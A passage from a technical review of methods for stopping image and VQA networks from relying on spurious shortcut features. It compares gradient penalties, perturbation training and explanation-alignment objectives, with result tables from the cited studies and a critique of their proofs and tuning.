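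For the patch in Decoy MNIST, the tangent vector v would be 1 on the 16 patch pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty would apply to the sum of those pixels' gradients. Ross and colleagues penalise each pixel's gradient separately, which corresponds to adding independent noise to each pixel, whereas v corresponds to a change in the shade of the whole patch.

Simard and colleagues also compared their penalty with training on distorted copies. A small network had to learn a one-input function that is flat around three points. It needed 1,300 passes when trained on three points with a penalty on the slope, and 8,000 when trained on nine points spread over the flat stretches. The distorted copies were so similar to the originals that each added little information.

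### Edits of any size

Leen (1994), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, gives a relation that holds for large edits too. Let t(x) be the edited input, with the same label as x. The error on the edited input is the error on the original plus the change in output, and squaring this gives

E[(f(t(x)) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − y)²] + E[(f(t(x)) − f(x))²] + 2E[(f(x) − y)(f(t(x)) − f(x))]

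On the right, the first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a paired-consistency penalty with the squared difference in place of the KL divergence. The third measures whether the network's errors on the originals correlate with the changes the edit causes in its output. It is zero if the network fits every label exactly or is invariant to the edit.

The last term matters when the core feature is imperfect. Take Alavi's example with one shortcut, in which the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%, and fit a linear model with squared loss:

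| Training loss | Weight of core feature | Weight of shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary loss plus consistency penalty | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Loss on inputs with the shortcut randomised | 0.80 | 0 |

The last term in Leen's formula cancels the ordinary loss's reward for using the shortcut, which the consistency penalty alone leaves in place.

For small edits, Leen's formula reduces to tangent propagation, with a penalty weight equal to the variance of the edits. Increasing the variance to imitate a very strong gradient penalty eventually breaks the equivalence, because the neglected terms grow faster than the penalty. Leen also notes that the equivalence applies only to the location of the minimum, so training may still proceed differently under the two methods.

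*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses the same link inside a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers. The method scores each number by its sensitivity to the shortcut and adds more noise to those with higher scores. The classifier is trained to predict the label from the noisy list and to keep its output close to what it would be without noise. According to the paper's analysis, this is equivalent to penalising the gradient and the curvature, with each number weighted by the square of its score.

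### A shortcut that the gradient misses

Suppose a shortcut x takes only the values −1 and +1, and in training it always equals the label. A network that outputs

f(x) = tanh(10x)

fits the training data almost perfectly. Its slope at both values is 10/cosh²(10), or about 8 in 100 million. Even with the weight of 1,000 that Ross and colleagues often used, the squared-gradient penalty is less than one in 100 billion. Yet changing x from −1 to +1 moves the output from −1 to +1. The network depends entirely on the shortcut, and its input gradient is almost zero at every training point.

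Adding small noise doesn't reveal the problem either. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise would have to exceed ten standard deviations to push x past zero, where the output changes sign. With a standard deviation of 1, about one in six noisy copies would cross zero, and the loss would rise sharply. Swapping the two values exposes the shortcut, because the output is then −1 for an example labelled +1, which gives a squared error of 4.

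The robust penalty of Ghitu and colleagues, which penalizes the largest gradient near each training point, works here only if the region it covers is large enough. The steepest slope within 0.5 of x = 1 is 0.002, but within 0.9 it is 4.2.

Most modern image networks use max(0, ·) units instead of tanh. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, points out that a tanh unit can have large weights and still be almost flat, while a max(0, ·) unit can reduce its slope only by switching off or shrinking its weights. But two such units can cancel. The function

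f(x) = −1 + 2 max(0, x + ½) − 2 max(0, x − ½)

also equals −1 at −1 and +1 at +1, and its gradient at both is exactly zero.

Many real shortcuts take only a few values. A hospital tag is present or absent, and a review contains "he" or "she". Neither the ordinary loss nor the gradient penalty constrains what the network does between those values.

### Smoothness between the training points

A gradient penalty did restore accuracy on the original Decoy MNIST, so something must have kept the output from changing between shades. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that this requires strongly smoothing the whole network, for example with the usual penalty on large weights.

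Heo and colleagues analyze Gaussian process regression, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A length scale θ sets how far the similarity extends, and functions with a large θ are smooth. Their model has two inputs, the second of which is the shortcut, and its slope along the shortcut must be zero at every training point. They give a lower bound on how much the output still changes when the shortcut moves by δ. The bound is proportional to δ and to the average value of 1/θ², so making it small requires a large length scale. The trainer of a neural network usually can't set a separate scale for each feature, so the network must become smoother in its core features too.

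Taken literally, the theorem is false. If every label were zero, the fitted function would be zero everywhere and would never change. The proof multiplies inequalities by weights that depend on the data and can be negative, which would reverse them. A simpler calculation supports the intuition. In this kind of model, the slopes at two points a distance u apart along the shortcut have a correlation of

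(1 − u²/θ²) · exp(−u²/2θ²)

This is 0.66 at half a length scale and zero at one length scale, so knowing that the slope is zero at a training point gives no information about the slope one length scale away.

Heo and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a three-layer network that classifies points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate is irrelevant. With the gradient penalty alone, the class boundary was nearly vertical beside each training point but curved elsewhere. Adding a strong penalty on large weights straightened it. They show that in a two-layer network with zero gradient at the training points, the size of the weights limits how much the output can still change. Consistent with this, Ghitu and colleagues later found that the weight penalty often mattered more than the masks.

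Ghitu and colleagues calculated how much the gradient on masked pixels could vary around each training image. On Decoy MNIST, the range averaged 497 after ordinary training and 4.4 with the gradient penalty. But on skin images with an added patch, the penalty reduced it only from 6,742 to 5,763. The certified version of their own penalty gave ranges of 0.9 and 1.3, respectively. Interval calculations overestimate these ranges, especially in networks not trained with them, but the contrast between the two datasets suggests that a penalty at the training points does not reliably control the gradient nearby.

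### Three ways to perturb the inputs inside a mask

Instead of penalising an explanation, Heo and colleagues change the masked inputs and require the network to keep predicting the right label. Their loss for one example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max over ‖ε‖∞ ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y)

where m marks the irrelevant inputs and κ is the most that any of them may change. As with an explanation penalty, the trainer needs only the mask. Heo and colleagues approximate the maximum in three ways.

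- **Average noise.** The program adds random noise inside the mask and averages the loss over several copies. When the noise is small, this is the method that Bishop analysed.
- **Worst case by gradient search.** Starting from the training input, the program takes seven steps that each increase the loss, staying within the allowed range. It may miss the worst change. In the example with two max(0, ·) units, the gradient at the start is exactly zero, so a search that began there would never move. A random starting point can avoid this.
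- **Certified intervals.** The program bounds each logit over all the allowed inputs, much as the certified version of R4 does for gradients. For example, if a = 1 and p lies between 0 and 1, then 3a − 2p lies between 1 and 3. The loss uses the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others, so a low loss guarantees the right label throughout the range.

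All three depend on κ or the equivalent noise level. In the tanh example with x = 1, an interval of ±0.5 gives outputs between 0.9999 and 1, which looks safe. An interval of ±2 includes the shortcut's other value and reveals that the output depends on the shortcut.

Heo and colleagues also derive an upper bound for perturbation training in the Gaussian process model. Let C be the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest input on which training has made the loss small. The change in output is then at most

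2C · (average of 1/θ²) · Δ · F

where Δ is the largest distance from the training data along the shortcut and F is the largest output. If training succeeds at every value of the shortcut, C is zero and the network needs no extra smoothing. This proof also has a gap, because it treats weights that may have mixed signs as if they were all positive. And even when C is zero, the output can vary by as much as the threshold for a "small" loss allows. The bound does express a sensible principle, which is that the network's behaviour is safest at shortcut values close to those it has trained on.

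On skin lesion images, the gradient penalty made training take 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, certified intervals 2.2 times as long, and gradient search 4.9 times as long. Heo and colleagues recommend certified intervals only for networks with fewer than four layers.

### Many irrelevant inputs

Perturbation training also has a weakness when the irrelevant region is large. Heo and colleagues illustrate it with a linear regression in which each of D irrelevant inputs equals the target y, and one relevant input equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant input. The best weights are then 1/(D + K) on each irrelevant input and K/(D + K) on the relevant one.

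Although each irrelevant input has become unreliable, the average of many of them is still accurate, because their noise cancels. The problem disappears if the trainer shifts all the irrelevant inputs by the same random amount. With K = 10, the total weight on the irrelevant inputs is as follows:

| Irrelevant inputs | Independent noise on each | One shift shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
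| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 9% |

Recolouring a whole patch resembles the shared shift. Replacing the patch's shade with a random one erases the old value instead of adding to it, and would bring the weight to zero.

Heo and colleagues give this as a reason to combine perturbations with a gradient penalty. However, a linear model has no curvature, so noise of variance s² is exactly equivalent to a squared-gradient penalty of weight s², and using both only adds their strengths. The gradient penalty therefore has the same weakness as the noise unless its weight is large. With 1,000 irrelevant inputs, reducing their total share to 9% requires a weight of 1,000.

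The calculation doesn't apply to worst-case changes either. In a linear model, these move the output by κ times the total absolute weight on the irrelevant inputs, however many inputs share that weight. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that limiting changes in output controls the irrelevant weights less well as the number of these weights, k, grows, because their bound on the weights' combined size contains a factor of √k. But their derivation changes one input at a time, and the factor disappears when all the inputs change together. In a deep network, the remaining difficulty is finding the worst change among so many possibilities.

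### Gradient penalties and perturbations together

Heo and colleagues tested the methods on a harder version of Decoy MNIST. Each image has a digit in one half and a coloured block in the other, and the two halves swap places at random. In the training images, the block's colour is a shortcut that reveals the label, but in the test images it corresponds to a different digit.

They also used two sets of real photographs. The first shows healthy and diseased plant leaves, which networks tend to classify by the nutrient solution in the background. In the test images, a constant colour replaces the background. The second is the skin lesion data of Rieger and colleagues, where the shortcut is a coloured patch.

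The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over three runs. For the digits and plants, each label is a group. For skin lesions, the groups are benign cases with a patch, benign cases without one, and malignant cases.

| Training | Harder Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 ± 5.4% | 54.8 ± 1.3% | 55.9 ± 2.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1% | 68.2 ± 1.4% | 60.2 ± 7.4% |
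| CDEP | 10.0 ± 0.7% | 54.2 ± 24.7% | 60.9 ± 3.0% |
| Average noise | 19.5 ± 1.4% | 64.5 ± 0.3% | 55.2 ± 6.6% |
| Gradient search | 51.4 ± 0.3% | 78.5 ± 0.3% | 64.4 ± 4.3% |
| Certified intervals | 47.6 ± 2.0% | 73.8 ± 1.7% | 64.2 ± 1.2% |
| Gradient search and gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4% | 76.7 ± 2.8% | 67.5 ± 1.1% |
| Certified intervals and gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6% | 80.1 ± 0.3% | 65.2 ± 1.8% |

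On the digits, combining a gradient penalty with either worst-case method nearly doubled the accuracy of the better single method. With gradient search over a range of κ = 3 and a penalty weight of 1, accuracy was 95.8%. It fell to 57.2% when the penalty weight was 0.0001, and to 30.0% when κ was 0.1. Gradient search without the penalty also needed large changes, reaching only 13.6% at κ = 0.1. This is what we would expect from the tanh example when a shortcut's values are far apart.

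To explain the gain, Heo and colleagues compared the networks' gradients on the two halves of the image. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the coloured half was tiny (0.0023), but still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had made the network less sensitive to the whole image. With certified intervals, the gradient on the coloured half was 6.7, but only 5% as large as the gradient on the digit. With the combined method, both the gradient on the coloured half and its ratio to the gradient on the digit were low.

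The digit results have some weaknesses. Heo and colleagues chose the settings using validation images in which the colour was already misleading. The figure of 46.2% for the gradient penalty alone is also uncertain, because a separate list of results for weights from 5 to 1,000 peaks at 36.2%. One entry in that list exactly repeats the figures reported elsewhere for a different method, which gives more weight to the worst-performing group. Both 36.2% and 46.2% are far below 95.8%.

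The benefit of combining certified intervals with the gradient penalty probably depends on the size of the shortcut. When Ghitu and colleagues used the version with small corner patches, adding the intervals raised worst-group accuracy by less than three points.

On the plants, gradient search alone did slightly better than gradient search with the penalty. But the test replaces every background with the same colour, so any method that makes the network less sensitive to the background will probably do well. Heo and colleagues also added noise of increasing strength to the backgrounds, and the advantage of perturbation training grew as the backgrounds moved further from those in the training data. With the weakest noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% for the gradient penalty and 67.2% for the penalty with gradient search. With the strongest, it was 34.8% and 50.8%.

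Gradient search with the penalty raised accuracy on benign skin lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it on malignant ones from 79.6% to 70.4%. The gradient penalty alone lowered accuracy on malignant lesions further, to 63.2%.

A more direct test of invariance is to edit the patch out. Heo and colleagues took benign images that had a patch and replaced the patch with its average colour, so that it looked more like skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with gradient search, from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with certified intervals, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for the one trained with both the intervals and the gradient penalty. The standard deviations after the edit were 9.5 to 17 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three networks still depended on the patch.

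Heo and colleagues also tested six classes from Salient ImageNet, which adds masks for relevant and irrelevant regions to ImageNet images. Their score is higher when noise in the relevant region does more damage than noise in the irrelevant region. It was 47.9 for ordinary training, 52.5 for the gradient penalty, 58.7 for gradient search and 65.0 for both. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty alone, but only to 94.6% with the combination. A gradient penalty strong enough to work on its own may therefore suppress useful features, and perturbations allow a weaker one.

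CDEP did much worse in the experiments of Heo and colleagues than in those of Rieger and colleagues, but the setups differed. For skin lesions, Rieger and colleagues started from a large pretrained network and reported AUC and F1, whereas Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and reported worst-group accuracy. The harder Decoy MNIST also has far more irrelevant pixels than the version Rieger and colleagues used, on which all the explanation penalties did about equally well. On the harder digits, adding CDEP to gradient search still raised worst-group accuracy from 51.4% to 64.2%, though adding the input-gradient penalty instead raised it to 95.8%.

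## Whether a better saliency map means a better model

Explanation penalties are based on the assumption that correcting a network's explanation also corrects which features the network uses. The tanh(10x) example shows that this assumption can fail. To find out whether it fails in real networks, researchers have to measure the explanation and the model separately.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In experiments with masks, plausibility usually means agreement with the area a person marked. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag, a saliency map that highlights the tag is faithful but implausible to a doctor, while a map that highlights the lungs is plausible but unfaithful. The paper's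 own example is a system with a separate component, trained on reasons written by people, that writes out reasons for each decision. Its text will sound sensible but need not reflect how the system reached the decision.

A penalty that compares a saliency map with a human mask rewards plausibility, which is how well the map matches the features people think the model should use. The penalty improves the model only if the map remains faithful to the features the model does use as training changes the model.

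### Chest X-rays with a misleading hospital or camera view

Viviano and colleagues trained networks with masks of the relevant area, then measured how well the networks generalised and how well their saliency maps matched the masks. Besides GradMask and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, they tried three methods that use the mask without penalising a saliency map. All three use a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask randomly reshuffled each time. Shuffling destroys the shapes in the background but keeps its range of brightness, and leaves no constant fill colour for the network to learn.

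*Masked training* uses only the shuffled copies in training and ordinary images in testing. *ActDiff*, short for activation difference, trains on the ordinary images and adds the penalty

λ ‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖₂

where x̃ is the shuffled copy and h is the list of activations in a layer near the output. The penalty is zero when this layer computes the same features whatever surrounds the relevant area. It is a form of paired consistency, applied to an inner layer instead of the output. The third method, adversarial training, trains a second network to tell from h whether the background was shuffled, and trains the main network to make this impossible.

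To score a saliency map, Viviano and colleagues kept as many of its highest-valued pixels as the mask contains. They then divided the area these pixels share with the mask by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1.

On the synthetic images, where a box in the corner indicates the number of crosses, networks with better maps usually generalised better. Masked training was an exception. Its networks learned to count the crosses, but their maps still highlighted the box. They never saw an intact box in training, so they couldn't learn the shortcut, but training did nothing to reduce their response to one.

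The first X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, and in testing 90% came from NIH. A circular mask excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly. The second task was to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in testing 90% came from the other. The masks for this task were boxes around the signs of disease.

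The table gives the average over ten runs. "Match" is the score for input-gradient maps, and the "no correlation" columns come from versions of the data in which hospital or view did not predict disease.

| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: match | Hospital, no correlation: AUC | View: AUC | View: match | View, no correlation: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
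| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

When the hospital was the misleading feature, masked training had the highest average AUC, although its maps were no better than those of ordinary training and its AUC varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.09). ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC. When the view was the misleading feature, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its maps got slightly worse, and GradMask produced the best maps but did no better than guessing. Across individual runs, those with better maps tended to have higher AUC on the synthetic images but not on the X-rays.

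Several methods hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. ActDiff cut AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the hospital task, and with masked training the model did no better than guessing on the view task.

Some of these results depend on tuning. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller weights for ActDiff in the search, AUC on the hospital task without a correlation returned to 0.93, but at a weight of 10⁻¹⁶, which effectively switches the penalty off. On the view task with the correlation, the wider search selected a weight of about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. A penalty that weak can hardly have affected training, so most of the improvement over 0.20 probably has another cause, perhaps the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training. The gradient penalty did not get a strong test either, because on both tasks with a correlation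 the search selected 0.0001, the smallest weight allowed.

The searches also relied on validation images with the correlation reversed. When the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, Viviano and colleagues fixed every penalty weight at 1. Masked training, which has no weight to choose, then gave the best test results on both tasks. Its AUC on the hospital task was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for ActDiff and 0.64 for ordinary training.

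Viviano and colleagues suggest that the maps were a poor guide because confounders can lie inside the mask. For example, a hospital's equipment may change the contrast of the whole picture, and the direction of the X-ray beam changes how the heart and lungs look. A network could identify the hospital or the view from the lungs alone, and its map would look right to a doctor. A map can also look wrong when the network has learned a relevant feature, because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, and a filter learned from the relevant area may respond to similar patterns in the background. They caution that they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts.

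Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, report a clearer counterexample. They trained a network on pet photographs in which the background correlated with the species, and trained its class activation map to match the marked animal. About 62% of the map's weight then fell inside the animal's box. But the network performed close to chance on images that showed only the animal, and swapping the background changed 74% of its predictions. This is possible because each position in the last layer of a deep network receives information from a large part of the image, so the position over the animal can carry information about the background.

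### Random regions in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image. Models often learn to answer from the question alone. If most training questions about the colour of bananas have the answer "yellow", the model can give that answer without using the image. The VQA-CP dataset tests for this by making the usual answers to each type of question different in training and testing.

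Two methods from 2019 try to make such models use the right parts of the image. The models receive the image as a list of regions, each described by a vector of numbers v_i. Both methods measure how sensitive the score of an answer a is to a region by adding up the gradient over that vector:

S(a, v_i) = Σ_d ∂P(a | image, question)/∂v_id

HINT, from *Taking a HINT* (2019), penalises the model when ranking regions by how sensitive the correct answer is to them gives a different order from ranking them by their importance to people. SCR, from *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019), only requires regions to be divided into important and unimportant ones. It penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, and also when the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

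*Taking a HINT* gives examples in which its method moved the saliency map to a more appropriate region. In one, the map covered the person's face for the question "Is the person screaming?", and the model answered correctly. In two others, the map moved to the right place but the answer was still wrong.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked whether the human cues caused the gains. They trained the same model with three kinds of false cue: inverted human scores, which marked irrelevant regions as important; a fixed random score for each region; and random scores redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP.

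| Cues | HINT: training | HINT: test | SCR: training | SCR: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, new on every pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Models trained on false cues did as well as those trained on human cues, with no statistically significant differences between them. The two kinds of model were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

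The human cues made the saliency maps somewhat more plausible, but the models were no more accurate. With human cues, the region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant in 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR. Both figures were lower with false cues.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties act as general regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the training data too closely. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points, and the model partly lost what it had learned about which answers usually go with which questions. This helps on VQA-CP, where the usual answers change between training and testing. On VQAv2, where they stay the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%.

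To test this reading, they replaced the cues with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether or not the answer is correct:

loss = BCE(p, t) + BCE(p, 0)

BCE is the usual log loss for a yes-or-no target, p is the model's score for an answer, and t is the target score. This crude penalty gave 48.2% on VQA-CP when applied to all the training data and 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1%. The loss is lowest at p = t/2, so a model that minimized it perfectly would halve every score without changing the order of the answers. The benefit must therefore come from fitting the training data less well.

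In a roundup of papers on the Alignment Forum, Quintin guesses that random cues work by limiting the size of the input gradients, which makes the model's behaviour smoother. This guess fits the case where the random scores change on every pass. No model can learn such scores, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to shrink all the sensitivities.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

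Ying, Hase and Bansal reply in *VISFIS* (2022) that human cues can help if training uses them in more ways. Their method, VisFIS, adds four objectives to the ordinary loss. Let x_e be the input keeping only the important regions, and x_u the input keeping only the unimportant ones. The method replaces the vector of each removed region with a constant.

- *Sufficiency* trains the model to give the correct answer from x_e.
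- *Uncertainty* trains it to give every answer the same probability when it receives only x_u, using the KL divergence from a uniform distribution.
- *Invariance* penalises the input gradient on unimportant regions, after scaling the whole explanation to a fixed length.
- *Alignment* rewards a small angle between the list of gradient scores and the list of human scores.

The first two are forms of data augmentation and the last two are explanation penalties. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) later tested them separately on images with planted shortcuts, and the explanation penalties mainly improved the saliency maps.

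Ying and colleagues found that VisFIS raised accuracy over ordinary training by 7.0, 3.1 and 2.5 points on three datasets with shifted answer frequencies. With random cues, accuracy fell by 3.5, 1.9 and 1.3 points instead, so the gains cannot come from regularisation alone. HINT and SCR changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. VisFIS gave a much smaller gain for LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, raising its accuracy on the first dataset from 73.8% to 74.8%.

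The next table shows each objective's results on that dataset, which contains computer-generated scenes with exact masks. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's scores for the regions and the human scores.

| Added objective | Accuracy, shifted test | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 0.29 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 0.16 |
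| Alignment | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| All four | 43.8% | 0.23 |

Alignment improved both the explanations and the accuracy, which is some evidence for the assumption behind explanation penalties. But the most accurate model had less plausible explanations than the ordinary one. Also, part of the benefit of sufficiency was unrelated to the human cues, since training on random subsets of the regions gave 39.1%.

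Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility matters only when the explanation is faithful. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions that an explanation ranked highest and recording how much the model's confidence changed. They sorted 4 million predictions into three groups by faithfulness. In the most faithful group, predictions with maximally plausible explanations had about a 90% chance of being correct, compared with about 12.5% for those with minimally plausible explanations. In the least faithful group, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy.

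We would expect this pattern if good reasoning leads to good answers, but it doesn't show that making explanations more plausible causes better answers. An easy question could produce both a correct answer and a sensible map. Explanation scores also didn't help predict which models would perform well on shifted data. Accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data, and the correlation was 0.861 after adding the plausibility and faithfulness scores.

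If faithfulness is the missing condition, developers need a way to test whether a saliency method stays faithful when a model is trained against it. Quintin proposes marking every feature that could help with a task, then penalising the model's saliency on all of them until the map shows almost no reliance on any. If the model is still accurate, it must be using some of those features, and the saliency method has failed to detect this. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a more robust method. The input gradient would fail this test on the tanh example, where accuracy could stay perfect.

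### Cues that mark the wrong object

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, give a different reason for the weak results of HINT and SCR. The models receive the output of an object detector rather than the image itself, and the detector may miss an object or mistake it for something else. If the question is what animal is in the picture and the detector has not recognised the cow, no cue can teach the model to rely on the cow.

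In GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, only 30% of the training questions had all their relevant objects correctly detected. The usual way of assigning cues makes this worse because it marks any detected object that overlaps the right location. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 had the right identity.

Reich and Schultz corrected the training data by adding missing objects, fixing wrong names and attributes, and marking only objects with the right identity. They did not change the detector's output in testing. The table gives accuracy under a shift in answer frequencies, on test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

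| Method | Usual training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

Correcting the objects helped even without any cues. It also raised VisFIS's gain from 1.7 to 6.3 points and turned HINT's loss of 1.1 points into a gain of 1.6. With the corrected objects, replacing the old location-based cues with more accurate ones added 2.4 points for VisFIS, but only 0.7 for HINT and 0.4 for SCR. The objection of Shrestha and colleagues therefore still has force against the two methods they studied.

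The correction requires a list of every relevant object in each training image, which few datasets have. On VQA-HAT, where people unblurred the parts of each image they needed to see, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit. VisFIS made the model rely more on the relevant objects but did not reliably improve its accuracy. Reich and Schultz note that this dataset has sparser object labels and that its questions often require common sense, so it is less clear which objects are relevant.

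### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Developers often look for shortcuts by inspecting saliency maps. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image in one class had a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

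They first confirmed which networks used the shortcut. They added the tag to images that a network did not assign to the tagged class and counted how often the prediction changed to that class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

They then compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the results for the input gradient and the tag.

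| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, both on images without tags | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row suggests that a map can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag if the user looks at tagged images. But the second row shows that the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For dogs, the normal network's maps resembled the tag even more than those of the network that relied on it. A penalty based on such maps could penalize a network for a shortcut it doesn't use. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

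The last row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Their numbers don't clearly support this, since by their own scale the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. However, a user would not normally have a shortcut-free network for comparison, and two normal networks might also produce different maps. A map of an untagged image has no tag to highlight, either.

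In another study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before, and only some were told that the model might rely on spurious signals. The study used three explanation methods. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. The third method lists the training examples that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

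| Explanation | Not warned: normal | Not warned: shortcut | Warned: normal | Warned: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one, but their median rating of it was neutral even after a warning. Only those who were warned and used TCAV tended to reject the shortcut model. TCAV can test for a shortcut only if someone has already thought of it and supplied examples.

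## Augmentation and explanation penalties tested on the same data

Several experiments have given both families of methods the same masks, or the same known shortcut, and compared the resulting networks.

### Patches, backgrounds and colour casts

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images in ten classes, onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The network has to name the item, which appears at a random size, angle and position. Each training set contains one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. It would match in 10% by chance, so even the weakest shortcut is informative.

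They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They added the four VisFIS objectives of Ying and colleagues to the ordinary loss, one at a time. Two of these objectives use edited images, which either show the item alone on a plain background or cover it up. The other two penalize the input gradient.

The benchmark has four measures:

- *Accuracy under shift* is the accuracy on 5,000 test images in which the shortcut is random.
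- *Reliance* is the accuracy on images that show only the item, minus the accuracy on images that show only the shortcut.
- *Plausibility* is the share of a saliency map's total weight that falls on the item.
- *Faithfulness* tests whether the pixels that a map ranks highest really matter to the prediction.

To measure faithfulness, a program blanks out pixels in steps, starting with those the map ranks highest. It then repeats this on a fresh copy, starting with the lowest. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after step i of the first run and 0 otherwise, and let Lᵢ be the same for the second run. Over n steps, the score is

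Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

The score is high if blanking the top-ranked pixels quickly changes the prediction and blanking the bottom-ranked ones does not. The cubed factor gives the early steps more weight.

Training on foreground-only images raised accuracy under shift by up to 4.8 points on average, while the gradient penalties raised it by at most 1.6. The penalties did better on plausibility, raising it by up to 14 points on average. Covering the item was the least reliable objective, and the benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all were used together.

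Foreground-only images helped most when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly correlated background. They made no notable difference when the training data had no shortcut, so the gains don't come simply from training on more pictures of clothes. With colour casts, the gains were smaller and less consistent, because the tint also covers the item and a mask cannot separate the two. The penalties were more competitive there, but their gains were also small and inconsistent.
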